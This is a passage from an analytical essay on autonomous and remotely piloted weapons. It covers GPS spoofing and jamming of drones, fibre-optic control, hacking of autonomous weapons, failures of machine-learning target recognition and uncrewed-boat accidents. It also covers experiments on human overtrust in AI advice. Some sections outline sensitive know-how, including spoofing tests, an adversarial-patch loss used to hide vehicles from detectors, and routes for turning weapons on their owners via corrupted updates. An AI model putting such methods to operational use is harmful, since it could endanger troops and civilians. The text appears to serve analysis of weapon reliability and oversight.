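No public evidence settles the matter, and each government had a reason to prefer its own version. The engineer's account is unconfirmed, but it describes an attack that autonomy would not prevent. He said Iran cut off the pilot and misled the autopilot, without taking over the pilot's controls.

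### The test at White Sands

Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas had tested part of this idea in June 2012 at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone, a civilian helicopter weighing about ten pounds, hovered some 60 feet above the desert at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent it false GPS signals indicating that it was rising, and the autopilot responded by descending. A safety pilot stood by to keep the aircraft from drifting out of control. According to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, the equipment cost about $1,000, but its software had taken four years to develop.

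The researchers concluded that someone with such a device could take short-term control of a civilian drone. They found that crashing one was much easier than steering it. To steer, the attacker has to continuously know the drone's true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will respond. The test drone used civilian GPS, so the test does not show that Iran could have captured an RQ-170 this way.

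The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a similar device with a year's work. Humphreys (2012) told Congress in *Taking It to the House* that no defence against spoofing was foolproof, but that affordable ones would make an attack much harder.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

By 2026 false satellite signals were sending armed drones into the wrong countries. Ukraine's long-range drones fly north along the Baltic coast to attack Russian oil terminals near St Petersburg. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad repeatedly sent them off course. On 7 May one hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia, and the next day a drone alert closed the airport in Vilnius. Lithuania counted 36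 spoofing transmitters in the region that could reach up to 450 kilometres, compared with three transmitters at the start of 2025.

Ukraine says that Russia diverted the drones on purpose, and Russia denies steering them. Researchers from Poland and the United States traced the interference to two sites in Kaliningrad, both next to known Russian electronic-warfare units. This is good evidence of who sent the signals, but not of whether anyone chose where a particular drone would go. The White Sands test makes it more plausible that the interference only led the drones off course, since that takes far less skill than guiding a drone to a chosen building.

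These incidents were losses of control that hurt Ukraine's own supporters, so if the restraint argument is right, Ukraine should have shown some caution afterwards. It apologised to the Baltic states and offered to send experts to strengthen their air defences. It also put more automation on board its long-range drones. The newer ones have cameras, antennas that filter out false signals, and inertial sensors that track position by measuring the drone's own movements. People still choose the targets before launch, but the drones rely less on outside signals.

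### Jamming on the front line

Jamming is routine near the front. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. She reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. In 2023, most of the small attack drones operated on two main radio bands. Their makers have since spread them over a much wider range of frequencies, and neither side has enough jammers to cover the whole range.

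The advantage can change quickly. The officer quoted by The Kyiv Independent says new Russian programming can overnight leave his unit unable to bring down a type of drone. For a time his soldiers could imitate the Russian pilot and send a command that made the drone disconnect and fall. Drone pilots on both sides have also moved their video to frequencies that some of his equipment cannot reach.

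Public figures on failed missions are rough and seldom separate jamming from other causes. About 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended targets, according to a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Guns and missiles account for some of those losses. Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones, which nobody can jam, miss their targets as much as 80% of the time. If that is even roughly right, drones fail for many reasons besides losing their signal, and removing the control link would prevent only some of the failures.

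A low success rate affects how an army attacks. If each drone has a 10% chance of arriving and the chances are independent, a planner needs 22 drones for a 90% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Jamming makes the chances less independent, because one transmitter can affect every drone on the same route. The planner then needs different routes or kinds of guidance as well as more drones.

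### Four responses

An army whose drones keep losing their signal can strengthen the radio link, replace it with a cable, automate the final stage of the attack, or use drones that need no link.

| Response | Control that people keep | What it blocks | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened radio link | Full control while the signal gets through | Most interception, false commands and simple jamming | Better jammers, and a constant need for updates |
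| Fibre-optic cable | Full control until impact | All radio attacks on the link | Snagged or cut cable, extra weight, cost, limited range |
| Last-mile autonomy | Choice of target, but no way to call off the attack once the link fails | Jamming near the target | Software may lose the target or follow the wrong object |
| Full autonomy | Choice of area, time and type of target before launch | All attacks on the link after launch | No recall; altered orders or software can misdirect the weapon |

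None of these responses protects the satellite signal. A pilot with working video may notice that the drone is in the wrong place and steer by landmarks. A weapon flying without a pilot needs its own way to check its position, such as the system on a recent Russian Geran drone that compares the ground below with stored images.

**Hardened radio links** change the least about who is in control. Ukrainian and Russian makers have moved from analogue video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, to digital links that hop between frequencies. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026* that Russia has also added protection against false commands. Some drones use mobile-phone networks or Starlink satellite terminals instead of a dedicated radio link, which makes the pilot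 dependent on a company's network.

A fibre-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries the pilot's commands and sends back clear video. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, against the Ukrainian force that entered its Kursk region in August 2024 and depended on a single supply road. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* says that the drones helped make the force's position unsustainable, and that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did. By mid-2025 Ukraine was also producing fibre-optic drones in quantity. Typical ranges were 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres.

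A pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable over tens of kilometres. This contradicts the usual case for autonomy under jamming, which assumes that a person cannot stay in control without a radio signal. The pilot can choose the target, watch it until impact and turn away if it proves to be a school bus. Pilots can even fly these drones into basements and tunnels, where radio control fails.

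The armies adopted fibre-optic cables because they let drones hit targets that jammers had protected, not out of caution. The success of fibre therefore shows that human control can be militarily useful, but not that the armies value control for its own sake. They may well abandon fibre if something cheaper works.

The price of high-quality fibre has already risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre. Russia buys it in bulk directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine's many manufacturers buy separately.

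The price of fibre affects which drone is the better buy for an army. Suppose that a radio drone costs $500 (an invented figure) and hits its target 20% of the time under jamming, so that each hit costs $2,500. Adding 30 kilometres of fibre at $4 per kilometre raises the drone's cost to $620, and it is the better buy if it hits more than 25% of the time. At $30 per kilometre, the drone costs $1,400 and must hit more than 56% of the time. The founder of one Ukrainian drone maker puts the cable for a 30-kilometre drone at nearly $1,000, compared with about $300 for a Starlink terminal, and some makers are returning to wireless control.

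Fibre also has physical limits. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and pilots fly slowly among trees to avoid snagging the cable, which gives soldiers time to shoot the drone with shotguns. Filimonov says fibre did not replace radio-controlled drones in 2025. He sells jammers, which are useless against fibre, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Molloy's interviewees describe the same drawbacks. No cable of this kind could reach an oil terminal near St Petersburg from Ukraine.

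Last-mile autonomy leaves the most important decision, the choice of target, to a human. Russia already uses it on some Geran drones. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has picked a target, the pilot can no longer change or call off the attack. How much that matters depends on how far the drone still has to fly. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, during which a civilian car could drive up beside the target. If the link fails ten kilometres out, the drone flies alone for six minutes.

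Building software that lets a weapon recognise and follow a tank is a bigger technical step than then letting the weapon search for one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. Filimonov had seen no mass-produced drones of that kind in 2025, though developers were testing them. Jamming has therefore pushed armies towards automated navigation and homing much faster than towards automated choice of targets.

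### Taking over an autonomous weapon

Weapons that operate without a remote-control link can still be hacked. A 2015 article in Defense One argued that a successful intrusion could do more damage as weapons became more autonomous. A hacker might ground a crewed fighter, but would find it hard to take control with a pilot in the cockpit. Someone who wanted to use a stolen remotely piloted drone would have to reproduce its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the intruder would need to change only the high-level orders, such as where to search or what to attack, and the weapon would carry them out.

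The White Sands test supports part of this reasoning. The Texas team had to manage the deception continuously because they were working against the drone's existing instructions. If an intruder rewrote those instructions, the autopilot would carry out the new ones without constant management.

The main weakness of this argument is that an attacker would first need access to the weapons. If a weapon has no data link, intruders cannot reach it once it is in the air, and Schneider's guest Horowitz said that effective autonomous weapons will generally have no such link. An attacker would therefore have to get in earlier, through mission-planning computers, software updates or parts from a supplier. Militaries can guard these better than they can guard a radio signal over a battlefield, but not perfectly. In 2011 a virus infected the ground stations from which American crews flew Predator and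 Reaper drones, and recorded the pilots' keystrokes. It is not known to have taken control of any aircraft.

Keeping a link only for emergencies is a possible compromise. If the weapon accepts only an order to abort, the worst an intruder can do with that order is waste the weapon. The enemy can still jam the link, though, so the commander has to decide before launch whether a weapon that loses contact should continue or abort. The enemy can defeat a weapon set to abort by jamming the link, but if the weapon is set to continue, nobody can stop it while the link is jammed.

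Scharre adds that people have some natural resistance to hacking. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will probably dismiss it as an enemy trick, and an artillery crew that receives its own base as a target will assume a mistake. A machine lacks this common sense. Engineers can write a rule against attacking anything behind friendly lines, but the rule depends on the weapon's position data, which spoofing can corrupt.

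He also warns that enemies would have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons on the forces that launched them. Jamming usually affects only the drones within range of a transmitter, but an intrusion could spread further because the weapons share software, and a corrupted update could reach them on every front.

Suppose that an army sends out 100 drones at a time. With remote pilots, it loses 60 to jamming. With autonomous drones it loses ten, but there is a probability q that an intruder has turned all 100 against the army's own troops. If a drone that attacks friendly forces does as much harm as losing 20 drones, the expected losses are equal when:

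60 = 10(1 − q) + 2,000q, so q ≈ 2.5%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a small chance of a takeover can cancel out a large gain from avoiding jamming. Autonomy is clearly better for the army if the chance of a takeover is one in 1,000, and clearly worse if it is one in 20.

The army counts the drones it loses to jamming every day, but it cannot observe q until an attack succeeds. None of the cases from 2009 to 2026 involved an enemy turning a fleet of autonomous weapons on its owners, and militaries have had few such fleets for an enemy to attack. A commander who goes by experience will therefore see a strong case for cutting the link, while the case for keeping it depends on a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

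## How machine-learning targeting performs in tests

A weapon that works without a radio link is useful only if its software recognises the right targets. Published tests of such software show three recurring problems. Trained models do worse in conditions unlike their training data, their confidence scores are often too high, and people can design patterns that cause recognition errors. Most of the tests use civilian or academic images, because armed forces rarely publish their own results.

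Testers count two kinds of error, missed targets and false detections. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and a detector marks 60 of them, along with 20 tractors, as tanks. Its recall, the share of the tanks it finds, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 75% (60 of 80). The 40 missed tanks are lost opportunities, while the 20 tractors could lead to unintended engagements. A single figure for "accuracy" can hide which error is more common.

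### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift occurs when a model encounters data that differ from its training data. Snow, a new camera or a steeper viewing angle can cause it.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven drone detectors from the widely used YOLO family on thermal infrared footage from three public collections and tested them on separate recordings. The best combination of detector and training footage missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was very small, flew in front of a cluttered city background, or was about as warm as its background.

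The choice of training footage affected the results more than the size or generation of the detector. Public footage contains traces of the equipment that recorded it, such as compression artifacts, timestamps and aiming marks. If an aiming mark usually appears near the drone, a detector may learn to rely on the mark and then fail with a camera that doesn't draw one.

The 40% figure is for single images, and an air-defence camera takes many images a second. These extra images may help less than expected, because a drone that blends into a warm wall in one image will probably blend into it in the next. If each image gave an independent 60% chance of detection, the chance of missing a drone in ten consecutive images would be about one in 10,000. The detectors were also small, with between 3 and 44 million parameters, and were trained only on public footage. An army with better footage might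 get much better results, but it could not run a huge model on a small drone, which can carry only a small computer.

*SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that detects landmines in images from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently perform better in unfamiliar conditions. The ranking of the detectors also changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so a military that buys the detector that performs best on familiar images may not get the best one for unfamiliar conditions.

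Engineers can recover some of the lost performance by adapting a detector to the new area. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory did this with detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. The adapted detectors scored 4% to 23% higher on a standard accuracy measure than detectors trained only on the original areas. This method needs information about the new area. An army will have plenty of images of a front where it has fought for years, but it may have few at the start of a war.

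Software can also detect the shift and warn that incoming images no longer resemble the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that engineers should judge such software on speed as well as accuracy. For a weapon, speed could matter more, since a warning that takes a minute is useless if the drone will hit its target in 30 seconds.

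### Misplaced confidence

A model that does badly in snow would be less dangerous if its confidence scores fell whenever it was likely to be wrong. The weapon could then hold fire or refer the decision to a person. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

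Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

A model might make 60 predictions at 90% confidence and get 45 right (75%), and make 40 at 60% confidence and get 24 right (60%). The first group is 15 percentage points too confident and the second is perfectly calibrated. Weighted by each group's share of the predictions, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

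Calibration often fails when conditions change. Programs can become over-confident or under-confident, and the error can differ between types and sizes of object, but over-confidence is common. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared programs that classify the ground by combining satellite photographs with radar images. Existing programs tended to be over-confident where cloud covered the ground. The confidence of the researchers' own program stayed close to the correct level, so over-confidence depends partly on a program's design.

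The best-known military case is a test of an experimental target-recognition program that Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described in 2021. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* recounts that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then switched to a different sensor, a different angle and several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was 90%. Defense One's original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, attributed the errors to too little of the right kind of training data.

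The Air Force test involved one experimental program, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a system built in 2026 would perform. But the gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy shows how a cautious rule for firing can fail. An army that considers one wrong engagement as bad as losing nine hits should fire only when the chance of a correct identification is at least 90%. At exactly 90%, the gains and losses from 100 shots cancel out (90 hits against 10 × 9). If the software reports 90% but is right only 25% of the time, 100 shots produce 25 hits and 75 wrong engagements, a net loss equivalent to 650 hits.

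Engineers can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with the right answers on a set of labelled images. In one common method, temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a constant that brings confidence into line with accuracy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that this assumes the labelled images come from the same conditions as the new ones. To correct over-confidence in snow, an army therefore needs labelled images taken in snow, which it could also use to train the model to recognise tanks in those conditions.

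### Patterns that deceive a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. The images of static that fooled classifiers around 2015 were adversarial examples that existed only on a computer. An enemy on a battlefield would need a pattern that still works when printed, placed outdoors and photographed from the air.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested whether such patterns could hide a car. They started with a digital pattern, placed it in aerial images, and repeatedly adjusted its colours to reduce this quantity:

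L = highest detection score + 0.01 × (unprintable colours) + 2.5 × (abrupt colour changes)

Reducing the first term lowers the detector's confidence score for a car in the picture. The other two terms keep the pattern printable and make it smoother.

In digital images, the most effective arrangement was a set of strips around the car, which cut the detector's scores by about 86% on average. Outdoors, a single sheet on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, worked better than the strips and cut the score by 66% to 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to the roof sheet being consistently visible. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them.

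The experiment shows that a cheap printed sheet can weaken detection in the real world, but the conditions favoured the attackers. The detector was YOLOv3, a model from 2018, and they knew everything about it, including its internal parameters. An enemy would rarely know that much about a weapon's software, but might learn it by capturing an intact drone. Because copies of a weapon share software, one captured drone could help an enemy design patterns against all drones of that type.

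A person looking at the same photograph would see a car with a poster on its roof. The system's mistake is one a human would not make, the kind of error that worried Scharre.

Hiding a vehicle mostly wastes the attacker's time and ammunition. The restraint argument depends more on deceptions that make a weapon fire at the wrong thing, such as a pattern that makes a friendly truck look like an enemy launcher. Woo and Lee did not attempt this. Their results give armies a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will find their targets, but that is a weaker reason to keep human approval than a risk of firing on their own forces.

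### Maven and human analysts

People also fail to recognise targets, as the mistaken attacks in Afghanistan showed, so a machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with the human error rate.

Few published tests compare machine-learning targeting with human analysts. The best-known comparison is of the American Maven system. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and human analysts did so 84% of the time. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

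People were more accurate than the system in these figures, but the figures don't include human accuracy in bad weather, when analysts presumably also do worse, and they don't separate missed objects from false alarms. They are also at least two years old, and developers have had time to retrain the models since. They are good evidence that the Pentagon used a decision-support system that was less accurate than its analysts, but not that today's version still is.

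*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), describes a test in which Maven detected a man on a video feed in less than a second, whereas one person had taken 40 seconds to notice him.

Working faster produces more errors as well as more correct identifications. Suppose an analyst takes 40 seconds per image and is right 84% of the time, while the software takes one second and is right 60% of the time. In an hour, the analyst identifies 76 objects correctly and 14 wrongly, while the software identifies 2,160 correctly and 1,440 wrongly. The speeds and accuracies come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. An intelligence unit looking for leads may prefer the software, since people can discard the bad leads, but an autonomous weapon would attack some of the misidentified objects.

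In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, algorithms had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Freedberg reports in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* that the algorithms produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked. In one example from TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A planner who had not checked the forecast could easily miss such an error. The general who described the experiment expected later versions to make fewer of these mistakes.

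A fair comparison of people and software would use the same images, time limit and range of weather for both, and would count misses and false alarms separately. It would also test them together, because software that finds objects quickly and an analyst who rejects false detections may do better than either alone if the analyst has enough time to look.

### Accidents with drone boats

Tests on recorded images leave out much of what can go wrong with a real vehicle. The US Navy had several accidents with uncrewed boats in 2025, while the Pentagon's Replicator programme was trying to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August.

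The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that in May more than a dozen boats running the defence company Anduril's Lattice software shut down during an exercise because they had not followed their instructions. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes it.

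The most serious accident happened on 23 June at Channel Islands Harbor in California. A support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

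Manson's book gives a fuller account, in an excerpt that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces:

1. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the drone's autonomous mode.
2. The autonomous mode came on. It required the drone to stay 80 metres away from all other objects.
3. The drone tried to get away from the support boat, but it was still on the tow rope. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the support boat capsized.
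4. The drone turned back towards the boat and moved quickly towards it, for reasons that remain unclear.
5. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up.

These events took about three minutes, and the captain could not take control of the drone. The instruction to keep clear of other boats is sensible in open water but was dangerous while the drone was attached to a rope. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents predicts this kind of interaction. The accident resembles the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an officer's order had an effect she did not expect.

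In July, at another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it at speed and flew over its deck. Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both the June and July accidents on a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

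None of these accidents involved a mistake about a target. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), Hehir, who argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, mentions the capsized boat alongside the dangers of AI-assisted targeting. The capsizing is weak evidence about targeting, because no software was choosing what to attack, and a boat that navigates badly may still have an excellent classifier. Wood and colleagues warn more generally that criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another.

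Failures of navigation and command still matter for armed vehicles, because a weapon that enters the wrong mode can attack the wrong thing even if it recognises every object correctly. The three minutes in the harbour roughly indicate how long a loss of control can last when several people are watching nearby. A drone that could attack once a minute could do a lot of harm in that time.

The Navy's test programme responded by adding a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode a boat is in. Rival companies began sharing safety lessons. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software was running on the drone in the June accident, according to Reuters. L3Harris said that it stood behind its software and that the operator who sent the message did not work for the company.

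Manson writes that the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. Such caution about an unreliable weapon fits the restraint argument, but it did not last long. Jeans (2026) reports in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* that the same type of boat, the five-metre GARC, patrolled during the war with Iran in early 2026, even though one became inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East. On 17 July the Navy drove a GARC carrying explosives into the hull of a retired warship near Hawaii. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026), the weapon worked as designed.

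That success came 13 months after the accident in the harbour. It shows that the Navy could make the boat hit a large, stationary ship, but not that the boat could choose the ship from among others, because an operator either steers the GARC or gives it a target to follow by radar (Military Times, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026).

Anduril responded to criticism of its failures by saying that it runs thousands of tests a year and that setbacks are a necessary part of development, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. This is reasonable, because a company that tests constantly will have more failures than one that tests rarely, and may build the safer product. A failure rate is hard to estimate from a list of accidents without the number of tests.

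### What a clean test record proves

Even a long series of tests without a failure proves less than one might expect. If a weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

so the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out.

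| Clean trials | Failure rates ruled out, with 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 60 million | Above 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |

Testers would need 30,000 trials without a fratricide to show that Scharre's hypothetical weapon avoids fratricide 99.99% of the time. The last row shows the standard Patriot would need to meet for a million encounters with friendly aircraft.

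The same arithmetic applies to hours of use. The Pentagon told Jeans that GARC boats had spent more than 450 hours under way on patrols in the war with Iran. Even if none failed in that time, the record would rule out only a failure rate above about one every 150 hours.

A weapon must be far better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate must be no higher than about one in 285,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

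At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, 30,000 missiles would cost $3 billion, so no army will fire that many to test one weapon. Testers can instead show the software recorded images, or carry the sensor on an aircraft without launching anything. Simulations are cheaper still, but they only measure how often the weapon fails in simulation, which can differ from how often it fails in the field. Woo and Lee's strips, for example, worked better than the roof sheet in simulation but worse outdoors.

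Images from the same recording are not independent trials. One of the collections that Lenhard and colleagues used has about 238,000 images from 220 recordings, or roughly 1,080 per recording. If the correlation between errors in the same recording is ρ, a standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (1,080 − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the 238,000 images are equivalent to about 2,200 independent trials. If a detector got every image right, the test would show a failure rate below about one in 730, instead of the one in 79,000 that the raw count suggests.

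The result also applies only to the conditions in the test. A weapon might fail once in 100,000 encounters in clear weather and once in 100 in snow. It would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 clear-weather trials without a failure. In a campaign where half the encounters happened in snow, it would fail about once in 200 encounters, 50 times the rate the test appeared to rule out.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. A pattern that fools a classifier every time may be so rare in nature that no random test would include it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every vehicle. Testers can usefully hire people to look for such weaknesses, though a team that finds none in a month has not proved that none exist.

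Software updates also weaken the evidence. A retrained model may behave differently on any input, so strictly speaking, the earlier version's clean record doesn't carry over. Engineers can quickly rerun old tests that use recorded images, but if they have used the same images to correct the model, a good score may only mean that it has adapted to the test. They then need new images, which people have to collect and label.

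A weapon that kept learning in the field would change without a new version to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification may lose its value once such a weapon meets conditions that its tests did not include, and that an enemy could use camouflage or deception to influence what it learns. The recent autonomous attacks it describes do not involve weapons that learn this way, so the danger is still in the future.

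Learning in the field could reduce the risk of mass failure. If 100 drones each learned from different experiences, they would end up running 100 slightly different models and would be less likely to all make the same mistake. But nobody would have tested any of those models in its current form, and a crew could not assume that one drone would behave like another.

Militaries can avoid most of this problem by letting drones collect data while keeping the model fixed. Engineers then retrain the model at a base, test it and send out the new version. This takes time, and an army whose enemy reprograms drones overnight, as in Ukraine, may not wait for another 30,000 failure-free trials.

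## Whether people can act as the safeguard, and what officers prefer

Because no affordable test can rule out rare failures, armed forces often rely on a person to catch the errors that testing missed. That person can prevent an accident only by noticing the error, and may also reject correct targets.

Suppose software proposes N targets, of which a share e are wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses a share f of the right ones. If every approved attack hits, then:

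wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

proper hits lost = N × (1 − e) × f

If ten of 100 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and refuses 10% of the correct targets prevents eight wrong attacks and loses nine hits. This review benefits the army if a wrong attack harms it more than losing about 1.1 hits would. A reviewer who catches only 20% of the errors prevents two wrong attacks and still loses nine hits, which raises that threshold to 4.5 hits. An army therefore has much less reason to keep inattentive reviewers.

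### Experiments with bad advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice is good.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Michael Horowitz, whose case for restraint rests partly on military caution, and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right about half the time, and participants could change their own.

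People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after getting its advice 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The 16% is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI; only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

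Changing an answer was not always a mistake. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following advice that is right half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine than of how much harm their deference causes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was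 right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

This is the best evidence that future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do, but the reason is unclear. The cadets were more skilled at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for civilians, but adjusting for skill did not remove the gap in resistance. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but acknowledge they cannot prove it. It could also reflect West Point's selection of students, or the timing of the tests, since the civilians took theirs in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

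Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the trials included correct advice, and people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

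Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Officers should pay attention to testing, but how much this helps depends on the quality of the information they receive. It would not have protected them from the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence and was right 25% of the time.

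People deferred much more in a study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of its two experiments, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians, and had to remember how one had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

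When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If their initial accuracy in those trials was also 72%, they must have changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for the bad advice. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer and became more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

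Holbrook and colleagues' 58% is a share of disagreements with the AI, while Horowitz and Kahn's 25% is a share of all trials with advice from the AI. If Horowitz and Kahn's AI disagreed with people about half the time, people gave way in roughly half of those disagreements, which is closer to the 58%.

All these participants knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues reminded theirs that mistakes could kill children, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part. Real danger might make reviewers more careful, but it might also frighten them and make them more willing to let a machine decide. The drone task also tested memory, because the picture reappeared without its marking, and its designers did not intend it to reproduce military procedures.

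*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises most earlier work on machines and moral choices for using brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options. An officer reviewing a target can often wait or ask for another drone to look. A reviewer who works with the same software for months may also learn its weaknesses or stop checking for them.

### Time, workload and reliability

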